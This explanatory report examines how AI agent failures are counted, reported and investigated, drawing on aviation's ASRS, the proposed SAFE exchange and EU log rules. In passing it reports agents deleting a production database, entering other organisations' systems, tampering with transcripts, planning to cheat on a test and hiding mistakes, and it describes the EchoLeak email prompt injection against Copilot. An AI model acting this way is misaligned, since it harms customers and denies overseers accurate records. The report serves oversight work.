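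The centre has continued the count as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. It recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year, according to *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The Hugging Face attack became public in July, and the publicity may have encouraged people to post about their own agents.

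Most of these incidents caused no significant harm, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) describes an agent that removed another gym member from the waiting list for a popular class so that its own user could get a place. Software developers posted most of the year's cases, so the Observatory probably records much more of what agents do to code than of what they do to invoices or payroll.

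METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is far more selective. It lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and scores each for deception and for how far the agent exceeded its task. It doesn't score cost either.

### Failures that nobody publishes

The PocketOS incident became famous partly because it made a good story. The agent took only nine seconds and then wrote what Crane called a confession, and both details appeared in headlines around the world. An insurer learns nothing about the loss from either. An agent that put slightly wrong prices on a retailer's invoices for three months might cost more, but the errors would be hard to notice and dull to read about.

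An incident is also more likely to become public when the victim wants attention. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes and invited journalists to get in touch. Many firms would rather their customers never learned that an agent had deleted their records. Aaron Rose of Check Point, a security company, hinted to ITPro that many more such incidents are happening without publicity. Check Point sells protection against them, so he has an interest in saying this, but the unanswered post on Railway's forum suggests that he is at least partly right.

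Developers know about more cases than the public does. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes an Axios report from September that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour by their models. Many of these may have caused no loss, but they far outnumber the cases in any of the public collections of agent failures.

People who do publish have their own interests. Crane had contacted a lawyer and had customers to reassure, so he had good reason to stress his vendors' mistakes. Abdelwahab spent much of his post promoting Railway's products for agents, and claimed that with one of them it is "not possible for an agent to go rogue". Companies also have more to say about a problem they have fixed than about one they haven't.

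Settlements keep some of the best cost figures out of public records. If a vendor compensates a customer, the two sides have probably argued over invoices, working hours and lost sales to agree on a number, and the agreement will often require both to keep that number secret. Public records therefore tend to contain the angry first account, from before anyone has added up the damage, but not the later, better estimate.

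### Why postmortems are still worth having

Despite these gaps, public accounts of PocketOS contain information that the official systems would have missed, because neither Article 73 nor SB 53 would have required the vendors to report the deletion.

The accounts also appeared quickly. Crane published his within two days, and Railway changed its API within a week. Both laws normally allow 15 days for a first report. Other Railway customers could read Crane's warning over the weekend and check whether their own agents could reach a token like his.

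Crane's and Abdelwahab's accounts give better technical detail than any of the official forms ask for. Both include the command the agent sent, with the token removed, and explain what the token allowed.

Anyone can read these accounts for free, and the AI Incident Database lets people download its entire collection. Because the accounts are public, each side can also correct the other. If Crane had filed a confidential report that weekend and never updated it, the record would show that PocketOS had permanently lost three months of bookings. A record based on Railway's report alone would show that the customer got all its data back, but would omit the drivers waiting for their cars.

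## Could confidential near-miss reporting work for AI agents as it does in aviation?

Confidential reporting could help engineers learn why AI agents fail, but it would not show how often they fail or what the failures cost. It has the same limit in aviation, where pilots and other workers send NASA about 100,000 safety reports a year, but the US government calculates accident rates from other data.

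The aviation model is attractive because it reveals failures that would otherwise stay private. A company whose agent nearly deleted a database has even less reason to disclose the incident than one whose agent did delete a database, because no angry customers are demanding an explanation.

### A warning that stayed inside one airline

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control as they approached Dulles Airport, near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Investigators found that another airline's crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

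The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who filed them. Aviation workers were wary of confessing to the agency that could punish them, according to *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, so the FAA asked NASA to collect the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with funding from the FAA.

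### What happens to a report

A pilot who mishears a controller and climbs past her assigned altitude can describe what happened on a NASA form, online or on paper. A strip at the top holds her name and contact details.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out the next steps. Two analysts read the report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. They combine reports of the same event into one record. They choose some reports for closer study and may telephone the pilot to clear up details. They then remove everything that could identify her, return the strip to her as proof that she filed, and destroy the original report. The anonymous version goes into a database that anyone can search and download. The analysts keep only a broad classification of the reports they don't study closely.

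The analysts are mostly pilots, controllers and mechanics, many of them retired. NASA does not let them hold continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

If a report describes a hazard, NASA may also send an alert to whoever can fix it, though it cannot order changes. In 2023 it passed on a concern about taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, and the airport agreed to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts from over 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280.

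### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) gives the pilot two kinds of protection. First, the FAA will not ask NASA for her report or use it in any enforcement action. Second, if the FAA learns about her mistake in some other way, such as from a controller, it may still find that she broke the rules, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if four conditions hold:

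- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident, or conduct showing that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of aviation law in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip is her proof of filing. She can file as many reports as she likes, but she can in effect use the waiver only once in five years, because a finding of violation counts against her for that long.

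The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. If someone reports an accident, NASA sends the report, with the person's name, to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. NASA sends reports of crimes to the FAA and the Department of Justice. The FAA states that, for all other reports, NASA has never breached the reporter's confidentiality.

### More danger or more candour?

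NASA received 106,087 reports in 2023. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month, although February's total was 8,846. These totals don't measure how dangerous flying is, though people are often tempted to treat them that way.

The FAA warns that the data should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends. It says that many people never file, either because they haven't heard of the system or because they think an event was too minor, and that willingness to report differs between groups of workers. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* also states that NASA does not verify the reports. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an aviation reference page, notes that people have nevertheless commonly treated the reports as a statistically valid dataset.

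The reports do provide a minimum count of how often a type of incident happens. NASA, quoted in doc.surf's *aviation safety reporting system*, gives the example of pilots who fly past their assigned altitude. ASRS received 34,404 such reports from 1988 to 1994, so at least that many overshoots occurred, and probably many more. NASA points out that a minimum is often enough to show that a problem needs attention. An insurer would need more than a minimum, because it has to know whether the true number is twice as high or 50 times as high.

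A rising count of reports is hard to interpret. In 2023, The New York Times found that near misses between aircraft in NASA's database had more than doubled in a decade. The newspaper thought it unclear whether flying had become more dangerous or people were reporting more, as quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Airline Close Calls*. NASA called the growth in its total intake that year a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

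The number of reports NASA received each year rose by only 18% between 2014 and 2023, so a general increase in willingness to report cannot easily explain why the near-miss count doubled. Pilots may have become more willing to report near misses in particular, analysts may have picked more of them for the database, or flying may have become more dangerous.

The number of reports also depends heavily on the amount of flying. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, from 107,879 to 65,656, because the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. The drop is not evidence that aviation became safer. Much of the growth that NASA celebrated in 2023 was a recovery from that low, and that year's total was still slightly below the 2019 total.

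A count of AI agents' near misses would be even harder to interpret, because the use of agents is growing much faster than air travel ever has. If reports doubled in a year, companies might have become more honest, agents might have become less safe, or customers might just have given agents twice as much work.

### Where aviation's accident rates come from

Aviation accident rates come from a separate, mandatory reporting system. Operators of US aircraft must notify the NTSB of an accident. The notice must include how many people were on board and how many died or were seriously injured, according to CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*. Statisticians then divide the number of accidents by hours flown.

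This works because the law defines an accident and a crashed aircraft is hard to hide. ASRS has neither advantage, and it receives no reports about flights where nothing went wrong. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, a paper from the ASRS programme, therefore describes incident reports as a complement to mandatory reporting, statistics and monitoring. Their strength is explaining why a person or system failed.

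Near misses can also be a poor guide to where accidents happen. Informa Markets describes a study of how often aircraft came dangerously close to each other in 50 busy US urban areas between May 2015 and April 2018. The US had 23 midair collisions over the same period, ten of them fatal. None happened in those 50 areas, and most were in rural or suburban places. That is a small number of collisions, but anyone who had used the study to predict their locations would have been wrong.

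NASA once tried to measure the rate of lesser events as well, by surveying pilots instead of waiting for reports. It asked how much they had flown and how many safety problems they had met, which in principle is enough to calculate a rate. The National Academies found that many of the answers were implausibly large, and that pilots seemed to have rounded their flying hours because they couldn't remember exact figures. It suggested that NASA could have asked them to check their logbooks. According to Wood (2009), in *Safety survey yields unreliable data*, the reviewers concluded that nobody should use the survey to measure rates or trends.

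Companies that use AI agents could avoid the memory problem, since the software can count tasks automatically. They would still have to be willing to share the count.

### Early proposals for AI

Kris Shrishak, of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, proposed a near-miss reporting system for AI in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2023. He argued that existing collections of AI incidents depend on the media, which report harm only after it has happened. If developers and deployers also shared near misses, others could learn how a serious incident was avoided. He thought aviation's voluntary, confidential and non-punitive approach could serve as a guide.

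The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a more detailed plan. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) asked Congress to fund a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub, at an estimated $10 million to $25 million a year. They wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run the hub because NIST, like NASA, works closely with industry and doesn't enforce rules. Companies, researchers and members of the public could all report, with the option of revealing their identity only to the hub's staff.

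The hub's incentives were weaker than the FAA's. Contributors might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, and employees would have legal protection against retaliation by their employers, but the plan had no equivalent of the penalty waiver. Croxton and colleagues thought companies would report anyway because it builds public trust and earns them favour with enforcement agencies. They also wanted the form to accept as much information as possible but require as little as possible. That would encourage people to file, but many would probably leave out the cost.

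In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues give a different reason for having a reporting system. Many of the risks of advanced AI depend on where and how people use it, so they may appear only after deployment, too late for laboratory tests to catch them.

### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a technology industry group that the chip company Nvidia had launched on 27 July, published a draft for a similar system, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) names NASA's system as an example to learn from and notes that organisations still had no widely adopted way to share AI failures in confidence.

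Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* describes three kinds of event that members would have to report:

- An AI system accesses or exploits another organisation's system without authorisation.
- It breaches confidential information.
- It keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised.

Members would also report certain near misses and preserve evidence, including agent traces. They would have to report an event whether or not anyone intended it. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was in a simulation would not excuse a failure to report, so the rule would cover attacks by agents that think they are still in a test.

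Members must tell affected organisations as soon as possible and file a confidential report with SAFE within four business days. They publish a preliminary account within 30 days "when appropriate", and give an update on repairs within 90 days. If there is credible evidence that customers' data was exposed, members must tell those customers within 72 hours, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

| | ASRS | SAFE, as drafted |
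|---|---|---|
| Who files | Individuals; some organisations pass on internal reports | Member organisations |
| Who receives reports | NASA | An industry exchange |
| Role of government | NASA runs it, the FAA funds it | "Non-controlling observers" |
| Main events | Hazards, near misses and inadvertent violations | Unauthorised access, breaches of confidential information, certain near misses |
| Events with victims | Excludes accidents | Includes them |
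| Deadline | 10 days, to qualify for the waiver | Four business days |
| Protection from penalties | Yes, under four conditions | None |
| What the public sees | Anonymous reports | Preliminary accounts when appropriate, recommendations |

SAFE is stricter than ASRS in some ways. Pilots choose whether to file a report with ASRS, whereas SAFE members would agree to report every qualifying event. SAFE would also ask companies to describe their failures publicly within a month, which pilots never have to do. This may discourage companies from joining.

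### Who is in charge, and who has joined

The draft proposes independent governance, so that no vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. It invites AI developers, deployers, cloud companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure to take part.

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official and a pilot, thinks SAFE is not independent enough. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, he recalls once mishearing a controller, flying through the corner of restricted airspace and reporting himself to NASA. He trusted NASA because it was a public body with no power to punish him and no commercial interest in the matter. SAFE has no equivalent body. He doesn't want governments to take over SAFE, but he wants public institutions such as the OECD to help define incidents and spread the lessons. He also thinks reports should stay confidential while the lessons become public by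 default, and that the company whose system failed should not be the only judge of what is safe to publish.

Nvidia has dealt with part of the problem by giving up its leading role in the alliance, which moved on 2 September to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the change because companies could now contribute without worrying that Nvidia controlled the work. But the foundation is not a public body, and the organisations that would file reports would also shape the system.

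The alliance had more than 120 members when it published SAFE, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed in July that their models entered other organisations' systems during tests. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at the cybersecurity company Exabeam, told Muncaster in *NVIDIA’s Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (2026) that the leading developers needed to take part.

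Their absence would matter less for measuring losses than for understanding how models behave. The alliance's members include Capital One and Visa, which could report failures of agents they used even if OpenAI had trained the underlying model. They would also know how much each failure cost them, although the agent's developer might have the best evidence of why it happened.

SAFE seems to be only a proposal. In September the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed it as a current request for comments, and by early December there was no public sign that it had begun to take reports. OpenAI announced its own framework for reporting misalignment on 16 September, along with six incidents, according to Wheatley (2026) in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. Misalignment here means cases in which a model's goals or actions depart from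 what people intend. In some of the incidents, agents had invented data, put files on the public internet without permission or hidden their mistakes. If each developer sets up its own scheme, analysts will have to reconcile several definitions before comparing numbers.

### Who is the pilot?

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) depends on people who saw something go wrong and have a personal reason to report it. It is not obvious who would see an AI agent nearly delete a database and have a personal reason to report it.

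An AI agent that makes a mistake has no licence to protect, and a promise of leniency would not make its account more reliable. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data wrote a "confession", and journalists had good reason to be wary of it.

A better person to report the near miss is the engineer who was supervising the agent and noticed the delete command in a log. But she may fear her employer more than any regulator. A waiver like the FAA's would not help her much, since it would only limit what the regulator can do. That is why Croxton and colleagues wanted protection against retaliation. SAFE's members are organisations, so an engineer's report would probably have to go through managers and lawyers before it reached the exchange, which might make it less candid than a pilot's report to NASA.

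Nvidia's Justin Boitano compares an agent's scaffolding to a flight recorder because it has access to everything the agent does. He told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and said investigators in that system can use data from the recorder. This confuses NASA's system with accident investigation, which is where flight recorders are studied. NASA relies on written reports and doesn't investigate most of them. The FAA warns that senior pilots' estimates of how far they dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the recorded figures.

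The comparison suggests that near-miss reporting for AI agents could improve on ASRS, because an analyst could check an engineer's account against an attached agent trace. But such a report would be much harder to anonymize than a pilot's few paragraphs, since the trace may contain customers' data, internal file names and the name of the product.

### Would anyone have a reason to report?

The waiver is valuable to pilots because controllers watch aircraft on radar, so the FAA might find out about a violation even if the pilot doesn't report it. Justin Flores, a reader who commented on Accascina's article, pointed out that nobody can watch AI companies in a similar way. The public usually learns about failures when the companies choose to disclose them. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after so many models had escaped from tests.

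A promise not to punish a company gives it little reason to report a failure that nobody would otherwise discover, which is a serious problem for the analogy with aviation. The promise may give a vendor some reason to report if a customer already knows about the failure, but those failures are the most likely to become public without a reporting system.

Accascina agreed that Flores had a good point, but replied that SAFE would at least provide a common system of record where there had been none. It can do that only if companies use it.

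SAFE's supporters think companies will report incidents. Security teams at different companies already share information about attacks, and the alliance is relying on this habit to make up for the lack of a safe harbour. Julien Soriano, a vice president at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. He said this just after the proposal came out, before anyone had to report an embarrassing failure under it. It is also easier for a company to share details of a criminal's attack than to admit that its own agent attacked someone.

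NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for US railways, and says that health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have developed their own. So the approach can work outside aviation, but companies might not use it without protection from penalties.

### Could someone use the reports in court?

The SAFE draft states that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights", as quoted in TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity*. If a company keeps a detailed record of its agent's mistake, a customer who sues could ask the court to make the company hand it over. TinyFish expects companies to respond to this risk, perhaps by defining incidents narrowly, writing bland reports or staying out of SAFE.

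Copying the aviation rules would not entirely solve this. The FAA promises not to use a pilot's report against her and to waive certain penalties, but its policy doesn't stop a passenger from suing an airline. NASA protects the pilot from other people mostly by destroying the original report and keeping no record of who sent it. An AI company could not get the same protection by destroying its own traces, because investigators would need them to find the cause, and the company may have a legal duty to keep them once it expects a lawsuit.

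ASRS also avoids the hardest conflict, between keeping reports confidential and giving victims evidence, by excluding accidents. When a pilot reports that she flew too high but caused no harm, usually nobody has a loss to recover. SAFE would include events with victims, such as a company whose confidential data an agent has exposed, and those victims have a fair claim to the evidence. After agents attacked Hugging Face, which helped draft SAFE, the company asked OpenAI for the agents' traces.

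A safe harbour would therefore be easier to justify for near misses than for incidents. A blocked delete command injures no customer, so legislators could protect the company that reports it without taking anything away from a victim. If the command had gone through and destroyed the retailer's orders, the retailer would want to use the vendor's report, and probably should be able to.

### Too many near misses to report one by one

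NASA's analysts receive about 400 reports per working day. Agents could easily produce more near misses than that. Suppose a vendor's customers run a million tasks a month, and a permission check blocks a harmful command in one task in 100. That vendor's agents alone would produce 10,000 near misses a month, more than ASRS received from all of US aviation in February 2026.

NASA copes with the number of reports by studying some in depth and only classifying the rest. A reporting system for AI agents could go further and collect individual reports only when a near miss was new or when only luck prevented serious harm. For example, an agent might delete a live database just after an engineer happened to back it up. For routine cases, the vendor could send a monthly count of blocked commands along with the number of tasks.

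Those counts could be more useful to a statistician than anything in ASRS, because software can record every blocked command even if nobody chooses to report it. They would need careful interpretation, because a vendor with stricter checks would block more commands and appear to have a more dangerous product, while a vendor with no checks would report no near misses. The counts would also exclude mistakes that no check detects, such as a plausible but wrong price on an invoice.

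### Ordinary mistakes

SAFE's three main triggers are about security. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Alliance Drafts SAFE Guidelines for Sharing AI Incident Data* describes SAFE's aim as turning incidents and near misses into "actionable threat intelligence". A security focus makes sense for a group that formed days after the Hugging Face attack became public, but most of the expensive failures by agents at work are not attacks.

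None of the three main triggers would apply if a retailer gave an agent permission to change its order records and the agent deleted them, because the agent would not have entered anyone else's system or leaked a secret. The triggers also wouldn't cover a customer-service agent that pays refunds to the wrong people or a recruitment agent that sends out contracts with the wrong salaries. The PocketOS case is less clear. PocketOS could argue that its agent's use of a stray password was unauthorised access to Railway's system, but the agent's vendor could reply that the password was valid and the storage belonged to PocketOS.

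*When it comes to AI incidents*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, explains why it is hard to use one form for both security incidents and accidents. Security teams need to know how an attacker could exploit a weakness and how many people know about it, because that determines whether it is safe to publish. Accidents have no attacker, and the article warns that if security specialists demand detailed attack documentation for every incident, they may obscure the information that matters in other cases. It suggests keeping a common set of questions for all incidents and adding extra ones for security.

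The Linux Foundation does describe SAFE in broader terms than the triggers suggest. Its announcement refers to AI systems that "fail in unexpected ways" and to failures in day-to-day operation, and SiliconANGLE lists "agent misbehavior" among the things organisations could report. The draft is open for comment, so it could still gain a trigger for accidental damage to a deployer's own data, which would cover cases like the retailer's. Reports would also need to include the cost of the damage, since the evidence Axios and TinyFish list consists of technical records such as prompts, permissions and tool calls.

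## What evidence is needed to find the cause of an agent's failure?

An insurer can learn little about future losses from the size of past ones unless it also knows what caused them. Suppose it pays 100 claims of $20,000 each, $2 million in total, after agents delete customers' data. If one faulty model update caused all the deletions, the claims should stop once the developer withdraws the update, but the next bad update could hit every customer at once. If 100 customers each gave an agent too much access, the claims will probably continue until those customers change their settings, and the insurer could insist on narrower permissions.

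Engineers need to know the cause of a failure to decide what to repair. In the PocketOS case, a change to the model, the agent software, the customer's token or the hosting company's deletion rules might have prevented the database's deletion.

### Three classes of cause

Ezell and colleagues adapt their framework from methods for investigating human error. In aviation, investigators using such a method look for causes at four levels: the pilot's unsafe act, the preconditions for that act, the pilot's supervision, and the way the airline is run. For agents, Ezell and colleagues propose three classes of causes: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

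System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same wherever it works. They are the training data and feedback, the learning methods, the scaffolding, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A fault in one of these can affect every customer, and even the developer may struggle to find it. After an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

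Contextual factors are specific to a particular use of the agent. The task may be vague or conflict with other instructions. A tool may be unavailable, insecure or more powerful than the task requires. The agent's information may be missing, false or planted by an attacker. For example, a customer-service agent that normally looks up a shopper's order history might give generic advice when a limit on requests blocks the lookup.

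Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent did, without assuming that agents think as people do. They divide these into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution. For example, a coding agent adding subscription payments to a website could overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscribers pay repeatedly, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling.

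System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, so "the agent misunderstood the request" is an incomplete finding. It doesn't identify anything a company could change. The classes also overlap. If training rewarded the wrong goal, an investigator could call that a system factor or a badly defined task. Ezell and colleagues would choose whichever label best points to a remedy. That is sensible for repairs, but two analysts could classify the same fault differently, which would make any count of causes unreliable.

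### What to report and what to keep

Some of the evidence is too sensitive for an ordinary report, so the framework separates what companies should report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks.

| Evidence | Include in the report | Keep for investigators | Causes it helps identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the models and scaffolding, including written reasoning; times and anonymised user and session identifiers | All three classes |
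| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training and test details, a log of changes, secure access to the system in severe cases | Mainly system factors |
| Tool information | Tool and version, what it lets the agent do and reach, how to use it, access requirements, data it collects on users | Attempted actions, responses and errors; how the agent gained access; the tool's state before, during and after | Contextual factors |

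Only the last item, the tool's state, comes close to measuring a loss. It could show that a database held 4,000 orders before the agent's command and none afterwards, but the framework does not include what the orders were worth.

Ezell and colleagues say companies should store complete logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation needs them or if the agent does risky work, such as helping with financial decisions. At the time of their paper, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage except where the law required it. Opting out protects a customer's secrets, but the customer may never learn why its agent failed because the logs weren't kept.

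### A worked example: EchoLeak

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the problem after researchers reported it.

Public information points to a cause in each class. The system factor is that Copilot's scaffolding filtered out neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. The contextual factor is that Copilot could read an inbox that strangers could send text to. The cognitive error is less certain. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for its user's request, or it may have recognised that the text came from someone else and followed it anyway.

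The remedy could depend on which of these happened. Separating users' requests more clearly from other text might fix the first problem but do little for the second. To find out which happened, investigators would need the email itself, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's outputs and its written reasoning. They would also need Microsoft's records of its defences before and after the fix to judge whether the fix was adequate.

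### The evidence SAFE would preserve

SAFE, the proposed industry exchange for reports of agent failures, has a shorter list. Axios reports that members would preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. The first three overlap with the activity logs in the academic framework. The other three concern access, which Ezell and colleagues treat as one part of tool information. SAFE's emphasis on access would help in a case like PocketOS, where the reach of one token mattered so much. Members would be safer storing a token's identifier and permissions than the working token, which someone could steal from the evidence file and use to break in.

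Axios does not mention software versions, records of recent changes or the state of the data before and after the failure, though its list may not be exhaustive. Without the versions, an analyst could see that an agent had too much access but easily miss that its behaviour had changed after an update the day before. SAFE's reviews might include this evidence, since the Linux Foundation wants them to cover everything from models and safeguards to human operations and the supply chain.

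The Open Secure AI Alliance, the group behind SAFE, also divides an agent system into seven layers, from the model down to the hardware. One layer allows or blocks actions at the affected system, and another handles containment and recovery. These are useful additions to the academic framework, whose three classes mainly cover why an agent acted wrongly. A failed backup, which can make a cheap mistake expensive, has no obvious place in those classes.

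Companies can already collect such evidence on a large scale. NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* describes a tool from Uber that links each prompt to the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. It handles more than 200,000 agent sessions a day on 30,000 devices. Storage periods are weaker. Microsoft's instructions for responding to agent incidents recommend keeping human approval decisions for three years after an investigation, but by default Microsoft keeps traces of the agent's permission checks for only 90 days.

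### The AI Act's rules on logs

The EU AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after sale, and monitor its operation. Article 12 specifies what the logs must contain, such as the start and end of each use, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of a recruitment agent therefore has to work out whether it must store prompts, tool calls or reasoning to meet the general requirements.

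Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period, and financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires. According to datenschutz notizen, providers must also explain to deployers how to collect and interpret the logs, and give authorities access on request.

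Six months of logs should be enough to investigate a deleted database, which people notice within hours. It may not be enough if a recruitment agent starts rejecting women in January and nobody spots the pattern until September. By then, the provider and the employer could lawfully have deleted the logs from the first weeks, when a change in the agent's behaviour would be easiest to trace. Flux Point Studios notes that the provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on sale, so investigators could study the agent's design long after the logs had been deleted.

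Neither duty directly covers a separate model developer or hosting company, but Article 25(4) of the Act may help. As worded in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, the article requires a high-risk system's provider and its suppliers of models and tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus also adds fines for breaking this rule. A provider could use the agreement to get the model developer's logs, although the article does not mention logs.

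All these duties start with the other high-risk rules, in December 2027 at the earliest, and will not cover the retailer's coding agent. GovAI wants governments to specify the data that developers must preserve for the most capable models.

### Why good logs may not settle the question

An agent's own explanation of a failure, such as the PocketOS "confession", may be wrong because the model generates it afterwards. Reasoning that the model wrote before it acted is better evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on a test. But they warn that written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced the action, and that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning can lead it to hide bad behaviour. Agents can also tamper with transcripts, as investigators found after the Hugging Face attack. The most reliable record is therefore one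 that the agent cannot edit, such as the hosting company's log of the commands it received.

In ordinary software, investigators often find the cause of a failure by reproducing it. Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring tools, points out that an agent may behave differently when given the same input again. Replays still have some value if investigators have the same model version, settings and environment, but they need to run many of them. Suppose an agent deletes the database in 3% of replays, and an engineer then narrows its instructions. Twenty replays without a deletion would be weak evidence that the change worked, because the unchanged agent would pass all 20 about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰). It would take about 100 such replays to bring that chance down to 5%.

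Evidence may also be spread across companies that don't know they are looking at the same event. Hugging Face could see that an agent had attacked it, but Arnold and Llerena note that five days passed before OpenAI revealed whose agent it was. In an ordinary failure, the model developer logs a request, the agent's vendor logs a command, and the hosting company logs a deletion. If each uses its own reference numbers, an analyst has to match the records by time, which is unreliable on a service that handles thousands of requests a second. Passing one identifier from company to company along with the task would make this much easier.

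Traces can contain personal data and trade secrets. Ezell and colleagues suggest sharing redacted logs first, then giving investigators fuller access under secure conditions, possibly at the developer's offices. But redaction can also remove evidence of the cause. For example, if an attacker hid an instruction in a customer's email and the email is redacted, an analyst reading the trace won't be able to see why the agent went wrong.

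### Dividing one loss among several causes

Suppose the retailer lost $80,000 because its agent deleted the order database and its only backup was unusable. The deletion would have cost $5,000 in repairs if the backup had worked, and the bad backup would have cost nothing if the agent hadn't deleted the database.

If an analyst enters $80,000 under "agent error" and again under "backup failure", the database will contain $160,000 of losses from an $80,000 event. The simplest solution is to enter the loss once, under an event number, and attach both causes as labels. Engineers can then estimate that preventing the deletion would have saved $80,000 and that a working backup would have saved $75,000. Those savings overlap, so adding them together would count part of the loss twice.

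An insurer that wants a total for each cause needs shares that add up to the loss. One way to calculate them is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each failure adds over every possible order:

| Order of failures | Added by the deletion | Added by the bad backup |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion first | $5,000 | $75,000 |
| Bad backup first | $80,000 | $0 |
| Average, used as the share | $42,500 | $37,500 |

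The shares add up to $80,000. This method's weakness is that someone has to estimate the cost of every combination of failures, and each extra cause doubles the number of combinations. Splitting the loss equally would be cruder but probably good enough for small losses, as long as every analyst used the same rule.

Two companies may be responsible for one cause, so dividing the loss between them is a separate step. For example, the hosting company might have stored the backup on the same disk as the database, while the retailer never checked that the backup could be restored. A record should therefore list the failed component separately from the companies that controlled it. Contracts and the courts determine who has to pay, whatever share of the loss the record assigns to each company. If the retailer and its three vendors all report the failure, they should use the same event number so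 that the $80,000 loss is counted only once.

If a faulty model update causes losses for 1,000 customers, each loss should have its own event number, and all 1,000 records should carry the same reference number for the update.

### The smallest useful record

Eight fields would probably be enough for two analysts to agree on which parts of the system failed:

| Field | What it helps establish |
|---|---|
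| Shared event number, with times in one time zone | Whether several reports describe the same failure |
| Versions of the model, scaffolding and tools, with recent changes | Whether an update was to blame |
| System prompt and user's request, word for word | Whether the instructions were vague or wrong |
| What the agent read before the harmful action | Whether false or planted information misled it |
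| Tool calls, responses and errors, in order | Whether the agent chose the wrong action or a tool malfunctioned |
| The agent's identity and permissions, and how it got them | Whether it had too much access |
| Safety checks and human approvals, with their results | Whether a safeguard was missing or failed |
| State of the data before and after, and the result of any recovery | How much of the harm a backup could have prevented |

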